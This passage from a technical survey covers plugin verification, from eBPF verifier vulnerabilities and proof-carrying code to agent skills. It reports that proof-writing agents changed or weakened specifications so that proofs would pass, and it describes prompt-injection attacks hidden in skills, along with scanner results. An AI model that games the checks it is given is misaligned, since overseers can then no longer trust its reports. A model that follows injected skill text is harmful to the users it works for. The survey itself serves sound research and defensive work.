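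*BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-2021-3600, a vulnerability caused by a small mistake in the verifier. A program puts $2^{36}$ into a 64-bit register and checks that the register is not zero. It then divides by the register's lower 32 bits, which are all zero, so the check does not prevent a division by zero. The verifier had not accounted for the difference between the whole register and its lower half. In CVE-2021-3490, a similar error in tracking 32-bit ranges let ordinary users read and write any kernel memory. They could then overwrite the record of their own permissions and become administrators.

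Lim and colleagues count 41 recorded eBPF vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, 28 of which concern memory safety. The verifier grew from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024, because each new eBPF feature needs its own checks. All of that code is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

Researchers have responded by proving parts of the verifier correct. In 2021, Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that its addition and subtraction of tristate numbers are sound and optimal, meaning that no sound method could give a tighter result. An automatic solver could confirm that the kernel's multiplication was sound only for numbers of up to eight bits, but the kernel uses 64, so they wrote a new method that they could prove sound, and Linux adopted it. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*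 (2026) replaced that method, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Rocq. The tool Agni has proved the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations sound for versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

These proofs cover only the range analysis, but the verifier also tracks pointer types, stops following some paths and checks calls to kernel functions. Lim and colleagues add that nobody has written a formal specification of the whole verifier, so there is no complete statement to prove.

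Even within the range analysis, a theorem can leave out a case that matters in practice. Suppose a register has the interval [0, 15] and the bit pattern 1111, so its value must be 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The "yes" branch can never run, but an older version of the verifier analysed it anyway and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. It then combined this with the bit pattern and got [15, 10], whose minimum exceeds its maximum. The verifier could not represent an empty set, so it reset the interval to all possible values and continued. It could then reject the program because of code that never runs.

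Agni's theorem is that the verifier loses no real value at a branch. An impossible branch has no real values to lose, so the theorem holds there whatever the verifier does. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports to this gap. In one case, valid networking programs failed verification when machines restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections. Their proposed check for empty sets slows verification by 1.48% on average.

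### Who may load a program

The verifier was originally meant to make eBPF safe for any user, but most Linux distributions have since given up on this and let only privileged users load programs.

A plugin that passes verification can still be unsafe, either because the verifier has bugs or because its model of the processor is too simple. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go, execute ahead, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. A processor may therefore briefly run past a bounds check that the verifier's model treats as impossible to skip. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's memory cache, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

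Ubuntu (2022) gave both reasons when it turned off unprivileged eBPF by default on its older releases. The only known way to carry out two new attacks of the second kind was to load one's own eBPF program. Gupta (2021) had already proposed the same default for the kernel itself, to match what most distributions were doing. The restriction was still useful in 2025, when a researcher reported another batch of eBPF problems. Openwall (2025) published advice to keep unprivileged loading disabled, and according to the distributions' discussion, doing so removed the exposure completely.

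An organisation that installs a third-party eBPF program loads it as an administrator, so this restriction does not protect it from the supplier. Jia and colleagues describe eBPF's safety model as "non-adversarial", meaning that it is designed to stop programming errors from crashing the kernel, not to stop attacks. Passing the verifier is therefore good evidence of safety when the supplier might be careless, but weaker evidence when the supplier might be malicious, because a malicious supplier can study the verifier's source code and look for an unsound operation.

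Accepted programs can also do harm without exploiting any bug. The kernel offers *helper functions* that eBPF programs may call, and the verifier checks only that the arguments are valid. Lim and colleagues mention one that reads the memory of any process on the machine. A monitoring plugin may need this function, but a malicious plugin could use it to collect passwords.

*Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. In one, a program fills only the beginning of a buffer and then passes the whole buffer out of the kernel, including whatever data was left in the rest. When the recorded commands were short, every record in the test included values that looked like kernel addresses, which can help an attacker target kernel memory.

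Lim and colleagues propose adding a sandbox that confines a program's memory accesses while it runs, so that an error in the verifier no longer exposes the rest of the kernel. The sandbox slows their large benchmarks by at most 4%. It removes the verifier from the trusted computing base for memory safety but does not address timing attacks.

### Formats designed to be easy to check

The eBPF verifier is complicated because it tries to prove that fairly free-form bytecode will never access memory out of bounds. Other systems restrict what a supplier can write and leave some checks until the program runs.

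*WebAssembly* is a bytecode that web browsers run, and many applications now use it for plugins. Its instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. Each instruction has a fixed type. For example, adding two 32-bit integers removes both from the stack and leaves one 32-bit integer. A program can jump only to the start or end of a block that encloses the jump, and each block declares which types it takes and leaves. The validator can therefore check that the types match by reading each function once, from top to bottom, without following separate paths or computing ranges of values.

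The engine that runs a module (a WebAssembly program) has to stop any access beyond the end of the module's memory, because validation alone does not prevent it. A WebAssembly version of the 800-byte program would pass validation without anyone proving anything about $u$. If a bug made it write past its buffer, it could damage the module's other data, but nothing outside the module's memory. Validation also does not require a module to stop running, so the customer needs a time limit.

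A validated module can reach the outside world only through functions that the application gives it, and it has to list the ones it uses. This makes its capabilities unusually easy to see. If "rankaj", the weather skill that stole access keys, had been a WebAssembly module, a customer could have given it one function that fetches forecasts and none that opens files. But a module can still misuse any function it is given. Validation does not check, for example, which documents a backup plugin sends or where it sends them.

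Google's *Native Client* did something similar for machine code in the Chrome browser, before Google dropped it in favour of WebAssembly. Machine code for ordinary PCs is difficult to check because its instructions vary in length. For example, the five bytes `B8 CD 80 00 00` load a number into a register, but if the processor jumps to the second byte, it reads `CD 80`, which on Linux is a request to the operating system. A checker that reads the code from the beginning would miss that request.

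Native Client restricted code layout and jumps so that a checker could find every instruction that could ever run in a single pass through the code, and reject the forbidden ones. Code was divided into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction could cross from one block into the next. Before jumping to a computed address, the program had to clear the last five bits of the address, which forced the jump to land at the start of a block. A jump to a fixed address had to land on an instruction that the checker had already read, and could not land between the instruction that cleared those bits and the computed jump that followed it.

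Suppliers had to use a special compiler to produce this layout, but the checker examined the finished code, so it did not rely on the compiler. An accepted program could not leave its own region or call the operating system directly. Like a WebAssembly module, it could still run forever, corrupt its own data, or misuse the services the browser provided.

Both designs accept a wider range of programs than eBPF, with much simpler checkers, because they check less before the program runs. The engine or browser then has to provide the remaining protection. For example, a bug in the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code can let a validated module access memory outside its own.

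### Moving the check into the compiler

Jia and colleagues built Rex mainly so that programmers would no longer have to rewrite safe code to suit the eBPF verifier. Rex replaces the verifier with the compiler for Rust, a programming language whose "safe" subset rules out most memory errors. It forbids unsafe Rust and provides safe versions of the kernel's helper functions. Where a size is known only at run time, the compiler inserts a bounds check, so nobody has to prove that an offset plus a length stays in range. A timer halts most programs that run too long, and Rex releases any kernel resources they were holding.

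The drawback is that Rex has a larger trusted computing base: the Rust compiler and its tools, Rex's library of kernel functions, and the code that enforces limits at run time. Lim and colleagues put the Rust code base at about 1.6 million lines, roughly a hundred times the size of the verifier. Priya and colleagues cite research showing that compiler flaws can let "safe" Rust code break Rust's safety guarantees, which a malicious supplier could exploit. Jia and colleagues accept this because Rex, like eBPF, is not designed to stop attackers.

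BeePL, by Priya and colleagues, is a new language backed by stronger proofs. Its loops are always bounded, and a lookup that may fail returns a value whose type makes the program handle the failure before using it. Where types cannot rule out an error, the compiler adds a check. For example, it makes `w1 % w0` return 0 when `w0` is 0, which prevents the division by zero in CVE-2021-3600. Priya and colleagues list ten known vulnerabilities that they say the design would prevent.

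A pen-and-paper proof shows that programs which pass BeePL's type checks satisfy its safety properties. The last stage of compilation, from C to eBPF bytecode, extends the CompCert compiler, and Rocq has checked the proof that this stage preserves a program's behaviour. The parts that read the source text and print code have no such proof and must be trusted, as must the pen-and-paper proofs, which no machine has checked. BeePL also does not verify how much stack a program uses.

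Rex and BeePL both examine source code, but a customer usually receives a compiled program. An attacker can ignore BeePL and write harmful bytecode by hand, and nothing in the bytecode shows which compiler produced it. A customer could compile everything from source if suppliers will provide it. Otherwise the kernel has to rely on a signature from somebody who ran the compiler. Lim and colleagues object that an earlier proposal to replace the verifier with Rust would leave the kernel unable to check for itself what the code can do.

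## Proofs supplied with the code, and the checker that must be trusted

When a verifier rejects a safe plugin, the supplier often knows why the plugin is safe. For example, whoever wrote the rejected 800-byte program can see that the offset and the size of the second write always add up to 800. In 1996 Necula and Lee proposed that suppliers write such arguments as formal proofs and send them with the code, which they called *proof-carrying code*. The customer's machine then only has to check a proof, which is much easier than finding one.

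### From a policy to a formula

The scheme has four steps:

1. The customer publishes a safety policy.
2. A program called a *verification-condition generator* turns the plugin's code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the plugin obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the plugin.
4. The customer computes the formula again from the code it received, and loads the plugin only if the attached proof is a valid proof of that formula.

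The policy includes the generator, the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which states what the customer's system guarantees whenever it calls the plugin.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction, it writes down what must be true just before the instruction runs if nothing is to go wrong from there on. Let $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ mean that the plugin may read address $a$, let $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ mean that it may write there, and let $\mathrm{sel}(m, a)$ be the number stored at $a$ in memory $m$. If instruction $i$ loads the word at address $s + n$ into register $d$, its condition is

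$$VC_i \;=\; \mathrm{rd}(s+n) \;\wedge\; VC_{i+1}[\,d \leftarrow \mathrm{sel}(m,\, s+n)\,]$$

The first part requires that the plugin be allowed to read that address. The second part is the condition for the next instruction, with $d$ replaced by the loaded value. A store works similarly but requires $\mathrm{wr}$ instead of $\mathrm{rd}$. For a branch, the generator requires, in each case, the condition for the instruction that comes next.

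### The table example

Necula and Lee apply these rules to their example of the kernel table with an entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag followed, eight bytes later, by a data word. The plugin may read both but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the entry's address in register $r_0$ before it calls the plugin, so the precondition is

$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8) \;\wedge\; \big(\mathrm{sel}(m, r_0) \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)\big)$$

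together with the fact that $r_0$ holds a valid 64-bit number. The plugin adds 1 to the data word if it may. The table below gives its seven instructions and the condition before each one. It is easiest to read from the bottom up, in the order in which the generator works.

| Step | Instruction | Condition before the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put $r_0 + 8$ in $r_1$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_0+8) \wedge \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8-8) \wedge (\mathrm{sel}(m, r_0+8-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8))$ |
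| 2 | Load the data word, at $r_0 + 8$, into $r_0$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_0+8) \wedge \mathrm{rd}(r_1-8) \wedge (\mathrm{sel}(m, r_1-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_1))$ |
| 3 | Load the tag, at $r_1 - 8$, into $r_2$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_1-8) \wedge (\mathrm{sel}(m, r_1-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_1))$ |
| 4 | Add 1 to $r_0$ | $r_2 \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
| 5 | If $r_2$ is 0, go to step 7 | $r_2 \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
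| 6 | Store $r_0$ at address $r_1$ | $\mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
| 7 | Return | true |

The supplier must prove that the precondition implies the condition before step 1, whatever the registers and memory contain. The proof is short because each of the three parts of that condition appears in the precondition once $r_0 + 8 - 8$ is simplified to $r_0$. The prototype found this proof automatically, and the checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

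Suppose an attacker intercepts the plugin and deletes step 5, so that it always writes. The kernel's formula then requires $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)$ whatever the tag is. The precondition grants that permission only when the tag is not zero, so the old proof does not prove the new formula, and no other proof exists. An attacker can change the code or the proof without detection only if the changed plugin still obeys the policy, so the customer does not need to know who wrote the plugin.

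### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs inside the kernel that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it stops. They wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions in hand-tuned assembly language.

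Checking the proofs took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds per filter, once, at loading. The filters then ran without run-time checks. The usual method at the time was to interpret each filter and check its memory accesses as it ran, which was about ten times slower. The filter that looked for a particular destination port had saved as much time as its check took after about 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the university's network. The core of the proof checker was only about five pages of C, so a customer who distrusted it could write another.

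Producing the proofs was harder. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee called a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it succeeded. When it got stuck, a programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic. The prover also could not find the invariants that loops need. None of the four filters contained a loop, but a 39-instruction checksum routine did, and Necula and Lee wrote its invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for ordinary programs. In the worst case, proofs could also be exponentially larger than the program. A later project, ExoBPF, tried to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF, but its developers gave up after finding the proofs too large.

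### Asking for a proof only when the verifier fails

In 2024, Sun suggested a more modest use of proofs. The kernel would keep the eBPF verifier's fast analysis and accept a proof only where that analysis was too coarse. This became the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Sun and Zhendong Su published in 2025. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, followed in 2026.

When the verifier cannot show that a memory access is safe, it builds the formula $P \wedge \neg C$, where $P$ describes the values for which the program takes the path to that access and $C$ is the safety check. The formula is true when the program takes this path and the safety check fails, so if no values make it true, the access is safe. A proof that no values make a formula true is called a *refutation*.

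In the 800-byte program, let $u$ be the length of the first stack trace and $o$ the offset at which the second one starts. The formula is

$$\underbrace{0 \le u \le 800}_{P} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{o + (800 - u) > 800}_{\neg C}$$

The program converts $u$ from 32 to 64 bits to compute an address, and the check converts the result back, so $o$ is not written as $u$ in the formula being checked. Cai and colleagues give a 33-step refutation that takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps remove these conversions to show that $o = u$, the relation that the verifier's intervals did not preserve. Others simplify $u + (800 - u)$ to 800 and show that 800 is not greater than 800. The last three assume the formula, extract from it the claim that the write ends beyond byte 800, and derive a contradiction. The proof does not need $P$ in this case because the sum is 800 for any $u$.

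An automatic solver called cvc5 finds these refutations outside the kernel, so nobody has to write a proof by hand. In BCF, the kernel pauses its analysis and sends the formula to the solver. In Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and stores the proofs in the program file. Each formula concerns one path and numbers of a fixed size, so the solver doesn't have to find a loop invariant. According to Cai and colleagues, the two systems let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

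### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

The kernel relies entirely on BCF's checker to reject invalid proofs from the solver. The checker has about 5,500 lines of C and supports 50 kinds of proof step, some of which involve a lot of arithmetic. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reported 13 bugs they had found while writing an exact mathematical description of the checker.

Because of one bug, the checker did not verify certain steps. It read the earlier results that each step relied on, then accepted whatever conclusion the proof gave. Legitimate proofs also use these steps, which made up 7.2% of all steps in BCF's own evaluation. The refutation for the 800-byte program contains one.

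Another bug was in a rule for comparing products. The rule replaces $y \cdot a < x \cdot a$ with the statement that $y \neq x$, $a \neq 0$, and $y < x$ exactly when $a > 0$. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer's numbers can wrap around. With signed 8-bit numbers, take $y = 64$, $x = 0$ and $a = 2$. The original comparison is true because $64 \cdot 2$ wraps around to −128, which is less than 0. The replacement is false because $a$ is positive but 64 is not less than 0.

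The rule therefore makes it possible to prove that a true statement is equivalent to a false one, and any statement can be proved from that. Cai and colleagues used the rule to forge a 13-step proof that "refutes" every formula, even one that is always true. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs of this kind, so a malicious supplier could use them to load an unsafe program.

An attacker can also write a proof that exploits a bug in the checker itself. One search in the checker stored its progress in an array of 64 entries but tested for a limit of 128, so a formula nested 65 levels deep made it write past the end of the array, over other data on the kernel's stack. This halts the machine if the compiler's stack protection is on; otherwise, the attacker can choose which code the processor runs next.

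### A checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues built a replacement called Keel. They first wrote it as a program in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically). They then proved that whenever this program accepts a refutation, no values satisfy the formula. The proof shows that each of the 50 kinds of step preserves an invariant, which is that every conclusion so far follows from the formula under test. So if the last conclusion is "false", the formula can never be true. They found the faulty rule for products when they could not complete its part of the proof. Keel's version of the rule requires enough bits to hold the product.

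The kernel cannot run Lean, so Keel also has a 6,616-line version in C. A second, 52,398-line proof shows that the C version accepts only what the Lean version accepts and never misuses memory. A third proof shows that the C version's running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size. Without that limit, a supplier could send a small proof that kept the kernel busy for a very long time.

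Cai and colleagues compared the two checkers on 1,588 program files from projects such as Cilium, which manages network traffic. Both kernels loaded the same 1,226 files and rejected the other 362. On a separate set of 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted all 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. They also ran both checkers on about 64 million randomly altered proofs, and Keel never crashed or leaked memory. These random tests exposed one unsound rule in BCF's checker that the attempted proofs had missed. Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of proofs. On these tests, the stronger guarantee therefore did not reduce speed or the number of programs accepted, though Keel used slightly more memory.

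### What remains in the trusted computing base

In the original scheme, the customer had to trust the generator, the rules of logic and the proof checker. Keel proves the last two correct, so the customer no longer has to take them on trust. The customer must still trust Lean, the definitions of computer arithmetic, the model of C and of the kernel's memory functions, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

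Keel also depends on the eBPF verifier to build the right formula. If the verifier leaves out a condition or describes the access incorrectly, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

A more serious limitation is that Keel uses proofs only after a rejection. In CVE-2021-3490, the bug that let ordinary users become administrators, the verifier wrongly accepted a dangerous access as safe, so Keel would have had no proof to check. Keel lets the kernel accept more safe programs without adding a new source of unsoundness, but it does not fix existing unsoundness. Necula and Lee's scheme does not have this gap, because it requires a proof for every access.

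Neither approach covers code that the plugin calls but the formal model leaves out. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that kernel developers keep adding helper functions to let programs get around the verifier's limits, and that these functions also bypass its guarantees.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models are a natural candidate for the work that Necula and Lee's prover could not do. Their mistakes matter little here because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Cai and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help develop Keel's code and its Lean proofs. The researchers chose the design and the theorems, and Lean checked every proof.

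The largest of these results is for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They verified the compiled machine code, so they did not have to trust the compiler. They proved, among other things, that ordinary programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages.

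The xv6 project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The earlier verification of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of C. The two projects proved different things about different kernels, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much effort was saved. But xv6 was harder in one respect, because its developers had not designed it for verification.

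Maintaining the proofs also became easier. Any change to the source code can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks many proofs. Agents repaired them within several hours each time. A supplier that releases frequent updates would need a similar way to repair its proofs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich guided these agents by designing the overall method, helping to design the intermediate layers of the proof, and writing prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, combines a language model with an automated search for proofs, with the aim of automating more of the process for large systems projects.

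The old obstacle is therefore much smaller for experts with a well-chosen theorem, but it remains for ordinary suppliers. None of these projects involved a plugin developer with no background in verification who asked a model for a proof and shipped the result. Large proofs are also slow to check. Some of the xv6 proof files took several minutes each, whereas the packet filters took a few milliseconds. A customer could check proofs as large as those for xv6 before installation, but not each time a program loads.

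Easier proof search also makes bugs in the checker more dangerous. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may find a flaw like the one in the rule for products, even if nobody asked it to cheat. This is a good reason to verify the checker before letting models write proofs for it.

### Who writes the specification

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a theorem, but it cannot check that the theorem is what anyone wanted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that this limitation matters a great deal when agents do the work. Early on, each function's specification was in the same file as its proof, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined terms until the guarantee was weak or even empty. It helped to put specifications in separate files and tell the agents clearly which files not to change.

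A more worrying case came near the end of the project. One theorem was supposed to show that the file system survives power failures, but it assumed that the computer restarts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, not the disk as the power failure had left it. The proof was valid, so the proof assistant accepted it. The agents had noted the problem in one of many bullet points in their design document, but the researchers had not read the whole document. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

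Models can safely write some specifications. In proof-carrying code, a supplier's model could write the loop invariants as well as the proof, because the checker tests both. An invariant that is false or too weak makes the proof fail but cannot make an unsafe plugin pass. Likewise, if the specification of a function inside the plugin is too weak, the proofs for the code that calls the function will fail.

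The safety policy is different, because if a model weakens it, every later step becomes easier and no proof fails. In Necula and Lee's arrangement, the customer publishes the policy and computes the formula itself. This protects the customer from a supplier's model, but not from a bad policy written by its own model. A model can still write a first draft, but a person who understands the policy's purpose has to read it, including its assumptions and definitions.

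That reader can also test the draft policy on plugins it should reject. In the kernel table example, the customer could delete the tag test from the seven-instruction plugin and ask for a proof that the altered plugin meets the policy. If the supplier's tools find one, the policy is wrong.

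## Agent skills written in natural language

Proof-carrying code works because every machine instruction has a specified effect, which the English sentences in an agent skill lack. This limits what anyone can prove about a skill:

1. What an agent does with a skill depends on how its language model reads the text.
2. That reading has no *formal semantics*, an exact definition of what every text in the language makes a machine do.
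3. So no proof about the text alone can limit what the agent does.

A proof about the agent's permissions can still do so, because permissions apply however the model reads the text.

### One text, many readers

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the model. They built 91 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck, and an installed skill contains an attack. Ten of the attacks came from real ClawHub skills, and the researchers added the rest to popular harmless skills. They gave eight models the same tasks and a minimal set of tools. The attack succeeded in 17 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

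The software around the model also affects how many attacks succeed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the number of successful attacks rose from 43 to 64 when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The number rose because the model got further through the skills' instructions and so reached more of the attacks, not because it had become more susceptible to them.

A language model is a program, and if its weights are fixed and its random choices are switched off, its response to a given text is fully determined. In that sense, its reading of a skill does have a formal semantics. But a proof based on that semantics would depend on the text, the weights and everything else in the conversation, so it would no longer apply once the customer changed models or the user made a different request. It would also have to cover a network with billions of weights, which is far harder than checking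 bytecode.

The third step can be made exact. Let $R$ be the set of actions that the agent's software permits, and let $D(m, s)$ be the set of actions that model $m$ might take after reading skill $s$. A limit that holds for every possible model has to include all of these sets, and together they contain every permitted action:

$$\bigcup_m D(m, s) = R$$

This is because, for any permitted action, there is a possible model that takes it regardless of the text. The skill $s$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so reading the text cannot tighten the limit that the permissions set. Real models are much less arbitrary, and none in common use is likely to delete a user's files after reading a recipe. But people know this from experience with particular models and could not have proved it from the recipe.

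Limiting $R$ is an ordinary software problem. If the agent's process has no network access, no skill can make it send data over the network, however persuasive its text. The program that blocks the network is conventional code, so the methods for verifying conventional code apply to it.

A program has to enforce the limit, because an instruction such as "never use the network" is only more text for the model to interpret. The limit also has to be narrower than usual. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that installing a skill typically gives it all the user's privileges. $R$ then includes almost anything the user could do, so a proof that the agent stays within $R$ is worth very little. Even narrow permissions do not prevent misuse. A skill that answers email has to be able to send email, and it could send the wrong thing to the wrong person.

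### What SkillFortify proves

Bhardwaj claims a soundness theorem for skills checked by the tool SkillFortify, and this seems to contradict the argument above. The theorem concerns *capability declarations*, in which a skill's author lists the resources the skill needs.

SkillFortify distinguishes eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, environment variables (settings that often contain passwords) and the shell, which runs commands. For each of them, a skill has one of four levels of access:

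$$\text{NONE} \sqsubseteq \text{READ} \sqsubseteq \text{WRITE} \sqsubseteq \text{ADMIN}$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "allows no more than". Mathematicians call this kind of structure a *lattice*, which means that any two levels have a smallest level that covers both. Here that is just the higher of the two. The check works as follows:

1. Search the skill for signs that it uses a resource. A web address implies at least READ access to the network, a request that sends data to a website implies WRITE, and a shell command implies WRITE access to the shell.
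2. For each resource $r$, take the highest level found. Call it $I(r)$, the inferred level.
3. Compare $I(r)$ with the declared level $D(r)$, and report a violation wherever $I(r)$ is higher.

Suppose a weather skill declares only READ access to the network, but contains a script that reads a file of access keys and sends it to a website. SkillFortify would infer READ access to files and WRITE access to the network, and report both as violations.

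According to the theorem, if there are no violations, then every time the skill accesses a resource $r$ at some level $\ell$, in any run,

$$\ell \sqsubseteq I(r) \sqsubseteq D(r)$$

The tool checks the right-hand part for each skill. The left-hand part relies on every access leaving a sign that the search recognises. Bhardwaj therefore limits the guarantee to a "modelled domain" and calls the tool sound "with respect to the operations it extracts". If a skill assembles a command from fragments while it runs, or reads a web address from a file, the tool does not extract that operation. Bhardwaj counts such cases as outside the theorem, not as counterexamples to it. The theorem also does not cover how a model interprets the instructions.

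This is a much weaker kind of soundness than the eBPF verifier aims for. The bytecode format defines what counts as an instruction, so the verifier starts from a complete list of them. Native Client imposed strict rules on the layout of machine code so that its checker would find every instruction. SkillFortify has no comparable way of finding everything a skill might lead an agent to do. For example, the sentence "Share the notes with the support team in the usual way" contains no web address, command or file name, yet an agent with an email account might well act on it.

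The levels are also too coarse for many policies. Fetching a web page counts as READ, but a skill can leak a stolen password by putting it in the page's address. READ access to files covers files that hold access keys as well as the user's photos. The "rankaj" skill, which stole OpenClaw's access keys, could have passed the capability check by declaring that it reads files and sends data, because a skill's author writes its declaration.

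There may be no useful declaration to compare with. OpenClaw does not require one. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that also compares what skills declare with what their code does. This comparison has the lowest weight of the scanner's five tests because declarations were so inconsistent even among harmless skills.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 artificially generated skills, half of them malicious, and reports an F1 score of 96.15% with 100% precision. *Precision*, $p$, is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and *recall*, $q$, is the share of malicious skills that the tool flags. F1 combines them as $2pq/(p+q)$. With $p = 1$, this gives

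$$q = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.9615}{1.0385} \approx 0.926$$

The tool therefore missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills. It missed all eight that had the same name as a company's private skill, and four of the eight whose names were near-misspellings of popular ones. Nobody could detect these from the skill's contents, since the deception lies in how its name compares with others. The tool also missed three of the 24 skills with *prompt injection*, text written to make a model act against the user's wishes.

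These results provide little evidence about the theorem. SkillFortify also searches for text patterns from known attacks, and this search alone accounted for all 250 detections. Bhardwaj had expected a further check for encoded data combined with network access to catch more, but it added none. Soundness does not explain the absence of false alarms either, because a sound checker may reject harmless skills. Bhardwaj attributes that absence partly to the harmless skills in the test, which a program had generated to contain nothing malicious, and states that the tool is "not sound as a malware detector".

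Bhardwaj also describes a sandbox, so far only a design, that would compare every action with the declaration while the agent works and refuse any action that goes beyond it. The sandbox's guarantee would hold however the model read the skill, because the sandbox would limit $R$ directly.

### What scanners catch

Without a proof, customers have to rely on scanners, which often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* compares three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. The three were a static analyser that looks for risky patterns in code and text, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to help analyse a skill's instructions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one.

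That percentage somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, while each of the others flagged less than 8%, so most of its flags could not have matched another scanner's. It accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. VirusTotal and the static analyser make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. Both flagged the same skill in only 586 cases, compared with about 343 expected by chance if the two scanners were unrelated.

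The comparison cannot show which scanner was right, because a language model, GPT-5.5, assigned the final verdict for 99.6% of the skills and the scanners' findings were part of its input. The model judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, probably because the evidence was often in bundled programs, which SkillSpector does not fully examine.

SkillSpector mainly warns about what a skill could do with its access. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that uses an existing login to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. The skill openly describes this behaviour, and the final verdict was "clean".

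To find out which attacks scanners miss, researchers need skills that they know to be malicious. Chen and colleagues made 266, mostly by inserting attacks into real harmless skills, and mixed them with 2,000 harmless ones. Their scanner looks for suspicious keywords, unusual patterns of bytes, data flowing from passwords to the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and mismatches with the declaration. It caught 62% of the malicious skills overall, but the rate depended heavily on the attack:

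| Attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 26 of 28 |
| Running a script from the internet | 8 of 29 |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 |
| Destroying the user's files | 0 of 11 |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the reasons for the failures are clear. A script that deletes the user's projects calls the same function as one that clears temporary files; they differ in which folder they delete and whether the user wanted that. The five prompt injections that the scanner caught also contained blocks of code, while persuasion written purely in prose contained nothing it could detect.

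Having a language model read a skill helps detect malicious instructions written in prose. Zhuang and colleagues ran several scanners on the skills from their 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged none of them. The best scanner from outside their project, SkillScan, combines text patterns with a language model and flagged 50 of the malicious skills. Their own language-model judge flagged 80, but they wrote its instructions using their own analysis of plausible attacks, so it would probably do worse on attacks that others devised.

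Such figures depend heavily on the test. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tried scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills set aside for the final test. Cisco's scanner, without its optional language model, caught 73 of the 80, whereas its static analysis caught only 26 of the 91 in Zhuang and colleagues' test. The attacks were different, and Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert. By that standard, the scanner also flagged more than half of the harmless skills.

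| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, no language model | Zhuang and colleagues | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| SkillScan | Zhuang and colleagues | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' own judge | Zhuang and colleagues | 80 of 91 | 2 of 50 |
| Cisco, no language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Cisco, with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
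| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

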